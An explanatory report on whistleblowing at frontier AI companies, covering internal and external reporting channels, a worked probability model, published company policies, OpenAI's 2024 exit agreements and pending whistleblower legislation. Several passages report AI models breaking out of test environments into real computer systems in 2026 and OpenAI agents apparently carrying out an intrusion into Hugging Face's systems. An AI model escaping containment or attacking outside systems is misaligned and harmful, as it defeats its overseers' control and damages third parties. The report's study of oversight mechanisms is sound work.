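# Whistleblowing by AI company employees: how internal reporting and external protections detect AI risks

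## What whistleblowing is and how a report leads to detection

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former worker reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to a person or body that can act on it. It has a long history in government agencies, nuclear plants, aviation and corporate finance. It matters at the companies that train the most capable AI models because hardly anyone outside can see how a model behaves before its release, so staff are often the first to notice a danger.

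Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a new model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model off the internet. The logs show connections that the sandbox should have blocked. She concludes that the containment is poor and the tests should stop. Her manager reads the same logs, attributes the connections to a harmless configuration error and wants the tests to continue. Both are sincere, and quite possibly nobody has broken a law.

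Her complaint may already count as whistleblowing, depending on the definition. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, an early attempt at a theory of the subject, noted that some scholars reserved the word for complaints that leave the organisation. Their own wider definition covers current and former members who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action", but it excludes mere suggestions for improvement. The engineer's case is close to that line because she thinks she is reporting a danger, while her manager thinks she is offering a suggestion.

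### The three channels

An employee can take a concern further in three ways. Internal reporting means telling someone inside the company, such as a more senior manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. External reporting means telling a public authority, whether a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislature. Public disclosure means telling the press or the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for member states, defines these categories in nearly the same way, but it counts a report as external only if it goes to an authority that a state has designated to receive such reports.

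### From seeing a danger to stopping it

Detecting a danger through a report matters only if someone then deals with it. Someone must see the danger, that person must report it, the recipient must understand the report, and the recipient must have and use the power to act. The probabilities of these four steps multiply, so one unlikely step makes the whole outcome unlikely. If each step has a probability of 0.7, all four happen only about a quarter of the time.

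Near and Miceli divided the process a little differently, into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. Their scheme has no separate step for understanding the evidence. That is reasonable for a padded invoice, but it is a serious omission for a sandbox log, which is harder to interpret. Any account should include the last decision, because colleagues see whether the person is punished and adjust their own willingness to report.

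Internal reporting makes the second and third steps easy. Talking to a senior manager takes little effort and gives no secrets away, and the manager can open the logs and check. Acting on the report is the weaker step. A company can stop its own test at once, but the people who decide whether to stop it may be the ones whose launch date would slip. The reporting channel can have the same conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI ran its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

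External reporting has nearly the opposite strengths. A regulator has no launch date to protect, and where the law gives it the power, it can demand documents or order a halt. But the engineer must take confidential material to strangers, perhaps at the risk of her job, and the official who opens her letter needs to know why unexpected network traffic from a sandbox is alarming. An authority may do nothing if it lacks the technical staff to understand the letter or the legal powers to act on it.

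Public disclosure reaches many people who might understand the concern, but none of them has a duty to act. It works through pressure, which is sometimes considerable. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how OpenAI backed down under media coverage after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. That story is easy for newspaper readers to understand, whereas a dispute over how to interpret a sandbox log would be much harder to publicise.

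None of the three channels helps employees notice a danger in the first place. An employee who works on one component may never see the evidence that would worry her.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the links interact. Suppose that ten employees see the problem with the sandbox, and that each reports it internally with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.03, so at least one report arrives with probability

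1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

Now suppose management has a 0.2 probability of understanding a report and acting on it. The internal route then succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.2 ≈ 0.19. Nearly all the failures happen because management doesn't act on a report, rather than because nobody makes one.

Where the internal route fails, let each of the ten go to an authority with probability 0.03. At least one does so with probability 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26, and let the authority act on what it receives with probability 0.5. The external route therefore rescues about 0.13 of the cases that the company has let pass, and the total comes to

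0.19 + (0.81 × 0.26 × 0.5) ≈ 0.30.

It is instructive to double each of the four invented probabilities in turn and leave the others alone.

| Change | Chance that someone acts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.300 |
| Each employee reports inside with probability 0.6 | 0.305 |
| Management acts with probability 0.4 | 0.469 |
| Each employee goes outside with probability 0.06 | 0.380 |
| The authority acts with probability 1 | 0.406 |

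In this example, doubling the number of employees who speak to their managers would achieve almost nothing, because management already had a report in 97 cases out of 100. On these assumptions, the company would do far better to change how it responds. However, the assumptions were chosen for illustration, and one of them is particularly doubtful.

The figure of 0.97 assumes that ten employees decide independently whether to report. But employees of one company share managers, rumours and stock options, so they also share fears and loyalties. Suppose the company has an open climate half the time, when each employee reports with probability 0.55, and a fearful climate the other half, when each reports with probability 0.05. The average probability is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one report falls from 0.97 to 0.70. If either all ten report or none does, the chance falls to 0.3 and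 the internal route succeeds only 6 times in 100.

A single event can set such a climate. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs, The Wall Street Journal reported in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for speaking out. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whichever account is right, news of the dismissals could affect whether other employees raise concerns.

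The two routes are not independent either. If management refused to act because the danger was not real, a competent authority would probably refuse as well, and 0.5 is then too high. After a refusal, some of the people who made the report will give up, while others will become angry enough to report outside the company.

### Why employees stay silent

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An unhappy member of an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and loyalty makes members less likely to leave and more likely to complain. Whistleblowing is a form of voice. If an engineer resigns over the sandbox and tells nobody why, the company loses a witness and the danger remains.

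Loyalty can also keep people quiet if they regard criticism as a betrayal, and Near and Miceli found conflicting evidence on loyalty's effect. They drew on case studies by Alan Westin, published in 1981, in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. These employees first went to management because they believed they were helping the firm, and turned to outsiders only after being rebuffed and punished.

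In early survey data, employees were more often concerned with whether a report would achieve anything than with punishment, the familiar explanation for silence. In 1981 the United States Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed a random sample of 12,000 federal employees, of whom 65% replied. About 80% named the prospect that a report would achieve something as one of the two factors that would matter most to them, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggested that an employee first asks whether a report would change anything, and considers the risk to herself only if she thinks it would. They added that people also need to know where to report. If this is right, legal protection alone will draw few reports from people who expect to be ignored. The answers came from civil servants describing their own motives more than forty years ago, so the exact percentages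 are weak evidence about AI companies.

In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that employees who observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when they had convincing evidence and when the wrongdoing was serious. The engineer's evidence looks unconvincing because her own manager interprets the logs differently, and the harm that would show how serious the problem is has not happened yet.

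The little evidence on AI staff fits the older pattern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies for *Call on AI Companies*, its appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many did not know, understand or trust the internal channels, and they suspected that a report would be useless or would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Campaigners conducted these interviews, so they show that the worry exists but not how many employees share it.

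### What the law protects, and on what condition

Retaliation is any harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report. The most obvious form is dismissal, but the European Union's definition also includes indirect acts and omissions, which would cover withholding a promotion. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. According to the guide *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, such laws typically also forbid employers to adopt policies that prevent whistleblowing or to punish someone they suspect of it. An employer may still break the law and fire a worker for reporting. The worker then has a legal claim, but may have to show that the report was the reason for the firing.

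According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, existing laws tend to protect whistleblowers only if their report concerns a suitable topic and follows an established procedure.

Under the standard of reasonable belief, the law protects a person who had good grounds for her report at the time, even if she turns out to be mistaken. Suppose the engineer saved the logs, checked them against the sandbox's rules and found forbidden traffic, but an investigation later traces it to a harmless test server. Her belief would still count as reasonable. A colleague who had only heard a rumour would have a much weaker case. Four AI companies accept this principle, at least on paper. They told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that their policies protect reports made in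 good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty.

The subject of a report causes more difficulty, because many whistleblower laws protect reports that someone has broken the law, but dangerous conduct can be legal. The European Union's directive covers "breaches", meaning conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn. Sayidali and colleagues say that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

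One way to close the gap is to protect reports that a company has violated its own safety policy. But the Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argued that a law limited to such reports would backfire, because a company could reduce its exposure by writing a weaker policy. The institute pointed instead to laws that protect reports based on how serious and how likely the danger is. For example, the federal statute for civil servants protects an employee who reasonably believes that she has evidence of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A bill for AI workers, still pending in Congress in November 2026, would likewise cover a company's failure to respond to a specific danger (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Under such a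 test, the engineer would not have to find a law that the sandbox violates, but she would have to explain what could go wrong and why it is likely.

### Three views

On one view, employees should normally report inside the company first. During negotiations over the directive, the Council of the EU (2019) gave the reason that internal reports help to resolve risks early and spare companies unjustified damage to their reputation. The European Union's final text requires member states to encourage internal reporting first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but it still protects people who go straight to an authority.

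The second camp doubts that AI companies meet those conditions. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to give AI employees legal protection suited to their industry, arguing that these employees see the risks first and cannot speak freely.

The third view favors checs that do not depend on a frightened employee coming forward, mainly outside audits and mandatory incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* provides much of the argument for this view. Its working group held that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models and that outside evaluators have no commercial ties to the developers. The group also recommended considering broader whistleblower protection, so one can accept the case for audits without dismissing employees as a source of information.

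People disagree, first, about how often management acts when action is expensive. If the probability in the worked example were 0.8 instead of 0.2, reporting externally would add only about 0.03 to the total, and the case for reporting internally first would be very strong. Advocates of audits and advocates of protected reporting also disagree about whether employees notice things that a competent auditor would miss. Anyone who favors external reporting has to say whether an authority could tell a real danger from a false alarm, and whether an engineer could give it enough detail to make that judgment without revealing the company's secrets.

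## The case for reporting inside the company first

The argument for internal reporting is about where employees should start, and few people who make it want to forbid them to go outside the company. OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that they may report to a public authority at any time without notifying the company, but strongly encourages them to use its own channels. An engineer who starts with her manager can still write to a regulator later, but she can't take back what she has already told a regulator or a newspaper.

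### Reasons to start inside

The simplest reason is speed. The engineer's manager could stop the test the same afternoon, which no regulator could do. Some companies also prepare for urgent cases. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its staff have an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. However, speed is a much stronger reason to raise a concern in ordinary conversation than to use a hotline. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to send an update within 30 days. That is prompt for a compliance department, but the engineer's test could be over by then.

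OpenAI puts more weight on expertise. It prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in the normal course of research and product work because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". The engineer's manager already knows which servers the sandbox is supposed to reach, while an official would have to learn this before judging the complaint.

Employees seem to share the doubt about officials. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier company staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and the question combines understanding with acting. They also draw a different conclusion from it, that governments should hire people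 who can understand such reports. California's attorney general had already announced plans to hire an AI expert. If other authorities do the same, the argument that officials lack expertise will weaken.

Access to evidence may be a more durable advantage. An internal investigator can open the logs, rerun the test and interview everyone involved, whereas a regulator has to request each of these things from the company and its lawyers. But people who control the evidence can also destroy it, so European law protects some public disclosures when the whistleblower reasonably believes that someone may conceal or destroy evidence, as OpenAI tells its staff in the European Union.

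Internal reporting also protects secrets. The engineer's logs might reveal details of an unreleased model or show an attacker how to get out of the sandbox.

The final argument for reporting internally first is that it preserves trust. Researchers often disagree about whether a result is worrying, and they probably argue more freely if they don't expect a casual remark to reach a regulator. OpenAI tells staff that it values and protects such disagreement. It also asks anyone who dislikes a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for most research disputes, but a manager could also use it to dismiss an engineer who is right.

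Employers are not the only ones who want internal channels to work. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 George Washington University study, which found that listed American firms with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company should not treat a lack of internal reports as a good sign.

### How a good internal system works

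Suppose the manager refuses to stop the test, and the engineer wants someone else in the company to look at it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates company policies on 29 points, which together describe the system she needs. Most of the points come from the European Union's directive, an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002) and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association.

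The company should first make reports easy to submit. It should accept them in writing, by voice and in person, from current and former employees, contractors and suppliers. An outside provider should run at least one of the channels. The engineer should receive written confirmation within seven days that her report has arrived.

An employee who reports a concern should be able to stay anonymous and still answer questions. An investigator who reads that "the sandbox is leaking" will want to know which test she means and what day it happened. OpenAI's reporting hotline, the Integrity Line, allows this kind of exchange, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that might identify the reporter. Such technical measures help less when only four people had access to the logs, because the details of the report may identify her even without her name. The company therefore also has to limit who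 sees those details.

Next, someone outside her reporting line has to decide what kind of problem she has reported and who should handle it. That person should ideally answer to the board, and should check whether any proposed investigator has a stake in the outcome. If the report is about a test in progress, it needs to reach someone with the authority to pause the test, because an investigation may take weeks.

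An investigation is harder to organise for an AI danger than for fraud. Investigators should be independent of the department under suspicion, but they also need to understand the evidence, and the people who best understand the sandbox may be the ones who built it. In their answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies mention two ways around this, which are to employ AI experts within the whistleblowing function or to let investigators consult experts elsewhere in the company while keeping the details of the case confidential.

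The engineer should hear about progress and any follow-up within three months. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for the reports it covers. Feedback lets her correct a misunderstanding and helps her judge whether to report outside the company. If she thinks the investigators got it wrong, she should have a right to appeal to an independent body or a board committee. Reports about senior executives should go straight to the board.

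After the case closes, the company should watch for retaliation for at least 12 months, because a poor performance review or a missed promotion may come long after people have stopped discussing the sandbox. The company should also track how the whole reporting system performs, including how many reporters stay anonymous, appeal, or leave the company afterwards. Without such figures, management cannot tell whether a lack of hotline reports means that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust the hotline.

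### The policies of five AI companies

OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer reported that this followed a public row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to seek permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied that the agreements had this effect. AIWI began campaigning for other companies to publish their policies in July 2025. Anthropic did so that December, but only for part of its whistleblowing system (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, and Meta's main policy was available only to the people it covers.

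The table therefore compares two published policies with three that outsiders know mainly from codes of conduct and survey answers. The scores are the institute's ratings, out of 10, of how clearly a company explains the right to report outside the company.

| Company | Who may use it | What they may report | Who handles AI safety reports | Reporting to authorities | Figures on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
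| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors; in the EU also former staff and others | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Compliance team with subject experts | Expressly allowed, no notice needed (10) | None |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members; apparently research partners too | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer; the president if the report concerns that officer | Explained (10) | Some, given informally |
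| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce | Breaches of law, Google's code of conduct or its AI safety framework; other credible safety concerns | Compliance/legal department has oversight | Explained, partly in private policies (10) | None |
| Meta | Employees, under a planned AI protocol | Breaches of its AI safety framework; dangers from catastrophic risk | Internal governance function, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | Explained, partly in private policies (8) | None |
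| xAI | Employees | Described only in survey answers | Overseer named only in survey answers | Allowed for imminent threats to public safety, the company says (3) | None |

OpenAI's policy has the widest scope of those published. Staff may report an unsafe model, weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process without having to show that anyone broke a rule. A misconduct report leads to an investigation, in which someone gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether there was a violation. For an AI safety concern, the Compliance team instead considers whether the right decision makers are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

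The deadlines differ too. The two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update appear only in OpenAI's misconduct procedure. The engineer would hear when the review of her safety concern had ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for that. The check for retaliation, 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, is also part of the misconduct procedure, and OpenAI says only that it "may" get in touch.

Anthropic's published policy has a much narrower scope. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not published. The engineer could use the anonymous line if the sandbox breached the scaling rules, but she would apparently have to use another channel if it was dangerous in a way they did not cover. When AIWI reviewed the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer,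 who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its protocol for AI risks. Under the plan, employees could report anonymously, and their reports would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, among others. This would quickly get a warning to someone who can act on it, though that person may also be the one who most wants the launch to go ahead.

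xAI has given little reason for keeping its policy private. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), its explanation was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". The same is broadly true of any company's internal policy, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. In its 2026 index, the institute drew on xAI's later survey answers and gave the policy 7 out of 10 for how broad and clear its scope is, but zero on all four points about AI safety. A zero can also mean that the institute had no information.

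A good policy also does little good if an employee's contract appears to contradict it. In July 2026 the institute gave Google 9 out of 10, based partly on the company's own survey answers, for stating that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. In October Andreas Kirsch, who had just left Google DeepMind over Google's military work, published a clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it forbade criticism forever and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law voids such a term insofar as it would stop a protected disclosure, but an employee who reads only her contract may not know that. Google responded that staff can use dedicated internal channels, and said in November that it had dropped the post-employment restriction for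 new hires. Existing contracts did not change, although an executive had told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

### What the outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's policies an average of 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6, OpenAI's 5.4, Meta's 4.7 and xAI's 1.0. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its published policy describes it. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

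Google's high average is more surprising, given how little it has published. The institute scores quality separately from transparency and gives companies credit for their survey answers. This is reasonable if the answers are accurate, but nobody outside Google can check its answers against its policies.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment based on the policy's published text, AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier three-page version, and found that the new 13-page version at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. The new version gives the central role to the Compliance team, whereas AIWI had objected to the legal team's control under the earlier one. But AIWI could not tell how independent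 Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It also warned that courts may not enforce a promise not to retaliate when a standard American employment contract lets the company dismiss staff at will.

Both organisations found almost no information on whether the systems work. All nine companies in the institute's index scored zero for measuring effectiveness, for independent certification and for monitoring retaliation over 12 months. Anthropic comes closest on measuring effectiveness. It has committed to monitoring and reviewing compliance with its policy, and AIWI notes that the company once gave some information about use of the channel in a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, encourages companies to publish such figures, so the AI companies fall short of its recommendation.

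### When the report concerns the people who receive it

Internal reporting works best when senior managers don't know about the problem and would want to fix it if they did. AIWI advises insiders to consider this before they report, along with how the company has treated earlier critics and whether they trust the people who will evaluate the concern. A leaking sandbox that nobody else has noticed meets the first condition. So does a mistake that would embarrass the company after launch and would take little effort to correct now.

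The hard case is when the managers already know. Suppose the engineer's superiors have read the logs, discussed them and decided to go ahead because a delay would make them miss the launch date. Her report gives them no new information. OpenAI's reviewers could correctly find that the right people had made the decision with sufficient information, and the test would continue. It is harder still if she believes that the executives who receive her report have misled the board about the risk.

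She would also be taking a personal risk. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported internally. It also reports that 75% of people who successfully blew the whistle to the commission had started inside. These figures describe different groups, so they only suggest that internal reporting carries more risk. If the groups were the same, people who started inside would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not. Some difference is to be expected, because an employer can only punish a reporter it knows about or suspects. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports.

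For the hard case, defenders of internal reporting propose an independent committee of the board. Its members do not run the company day to day, so they have less at stake in a particular launch date, and the board can overrule the chief executive. The committee would also keep most of the advantages of internal reporting, because it could obtain the logs without a legal dispute and meet the same week.

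For this to work, the engineer needs a way to reach the committee that does not go through the people she is complaining about. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, but concerns go first to the Compliance team, which works with subject experts and may escalate them to the committee. AIWI found no direct path for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The published policy lists no such channel, so AIWI's reading seems better. Google also received full marks, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI received zero.

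The committee would also need its own technical advice and the power to stop a launch. Otherwise the directors would rely on management to explain the sandbox logs, and they could only express concern about a launch. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises on such decisions.

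Even a committee with all of these powers may want the launch as much as management does, for instance because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The engineer would then have nobody to appeal to inside the company. OpenAI's own policy lists an outside option, the California Attorney General's hotline, for reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues.

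## The case for legal protection when employees report outside

An engineer who calls the California attorney general's hotline about a leaking sandbox risks more personally than one who emails a board committee, because her employer may treat the call as a breach of confidentiality. Advocates of legal protection want the law to bar the company from punishing her for calling.

Supporters of protection for employees who report outside their companies differ in how far they would go. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor. In remarks his office published, Grassley compared the government to a referee in a free market and said that companies would keep their rights to confidentiality. The National Whistleblower Center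 and 21 other groups backed the bill in a joint letter, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from his office. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants Congress to go further than the current bills. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter addressed to the companies rather than Congress, asking them not to retaliate even for some disclosures to the public.

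Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented a group of OpenAI employees without charge in 2024, argued that staff are an important line of defence, but only if they can speak without fear of retribution.

Advocates of legal protection make roughly the same argument. AI companies profit from speed, so they have a motive to discount warnings. Their employees see the dangers before anyone outside does. Ordinary whistleblower law often does not help, because many grave AI risks involve no illegal conduct. A company also handles internal reports better when it knows that staff can report outside.

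### How well the argument holds up

Commercial pressure is the easiest part of the case to show. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and doubted that special corporate governance structures could change this. The sums involved have grown since then. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

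But a company worth that much also has a lot to lose from a disaster. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The argument should therefore assume only that companies sometimes put speed ahead of safety. They are most likely to do so when the harm is uncertain and would fall mainly on outsiders, which fairly describes these breakouts. Both pauses also came after the models had got out, whereas an employee's report is most useful beforehand.

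Insiders still see much of the evidence of risk first, though less of it than in 2024. That year, the letter's signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. California, New York and Illinois have since passed AI safety laws that require companies to disclose more. Outsiders also sometimes notice a problem first. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

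Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to argue for legal protection. They imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect her. They don't claim that anyone at OpenAI foresaw it. The example shows a gap in the law, but not that a protected report would have prevented the attack.

Grassley's bill would partly close that gap because it would also cover dangers that are legal, although his own examples of whistleblowers are mostly people who think that someone has broken a law or is stealing taxpayers' money. The new state laws also narrow the gap somewhat, because conduct that used to be merely risky may now break a legal duty. California's law also protects some employees directly, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics say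 late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, so whistleblowers in finance gained these protections after the damage was done. Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to protect AI employees before a comparable catastrophe. Legislators already have some evidence of how AI companies keep their staff quiet, which lowers the risk that they will guess wrong by acting early.

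### Whether an outside route improves the inside one

The least tested part of the argument is the claim that internal channels work better when managers know that staff can report outside the company. The reasoning is that a manager who can bury a report without consequences only has to think about the delay to the launch. If she expects a regulator to hear about the report, she also has to consider an investigation, and perhaps a finding that she knew about the danger and did nothing.

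In the earlier worked example, management acted on a report with probability 0.2, and the outside route raised the chance that someone would deal with the danger from 0.19 to 0.30. If the prospect of an outside report also made management more careful, and raised its probability of acting to 0.3, that chance would reach 0.38. The threat of outside reports would then add 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.11 added by the reports themselves.

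However, management could also become less likely to act. Managers who fear leaks might show the sandbox logs to fewer people or send every complaint through the lawyers. If management's probability of acting fell to 0.1, the total would be 0.22, barely above the 0.19 from the internal route alone.

Nobody seems to have measured either effect at an AI company. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign, argues that public pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He attributes this partly to people in the companies who want to do the right thing, and partly to the companies' fear of losing staff. If he is right, managers respond to what employees might do next. But he is describing the threat of resignation, which may work quite differently from a letter to a regulator.

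### How OpenAI's exit agreements bought silence

The best evidence that AI companies have kept employees quiet comes from OpenAI's contracts in 2024. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned.

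Most employers who want silence have to pay extra for it, but OpenAI could buy it with money that its employees already regarded as theirs. For many early staff, that money was most of what they owned. Because the terms were secret, an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were satisfied or bound by contract.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety questions, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After the press coverage, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the provision should never have been in the documents. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the non-disparagement terms. This happened mostly because Kokotajlo was willing to lose the money, journalists were interested, and OpenAI cared a good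 deal about its reputation at the time, and the law had little to do with it. An employee with a mortgage and a less newsworthy contract could not count on the same result.

In July 2024, whistleblowers made a related complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Washington Post reported their allegations that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive rewards for such information. The commission's rules forbid companies from impeding anyone who tries to tell it about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A clause can therefore break the rule and cause harm even if the company never sues anyone. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed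 non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

These were allegations, and the commission's rule they relied on protects only people who talk about securities violations. It would not help the engineer with the sandbox unless the company had also misled investors, for example by telling them that its containment was secure.

### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI no longer uses its contracts of early 2024, and its current policy expressly allows reports to authorities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, quit Anthropic that September and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In November he still held his OpenAI equity, The Standard reported. Under the old terms, a former employee who had signed could have lost it for saying much less. OpenAI's practice does seem to have changed along with its policy, though one famous case doesn't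 show how it would treat an unknown critic. The dispute over Google DeepMind's lifetime clause suggests that the wider industry has been slower to change.

Less has changed in federal law. Grassley tried and failed to fast-track his bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Under that draft, however, only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a dangerous model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Wiblin objects that this would make it extremely hard for anyone to stop a reckless company. If he is right, the engineer could report safely, but the authority that received the report could do little about it.

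Contracts are only one way to keep employees quiet. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denies the allegation. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but better exit contracts would not have helped her. If OpenAI fired her for her objections, she would have needed a law against retaliation and a way to prove the company's motive.

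### What the Right to Warn signatories asked for

The signatories published their letter on 4 June 2024, shortly after the row over the exit agreements. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Only one current employee of any company, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The anonymity suggests that OpenAI's staff thought the company might retaliate, though it doesn't prove that it would have. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

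*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains four commitments for companies to adopt:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
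3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

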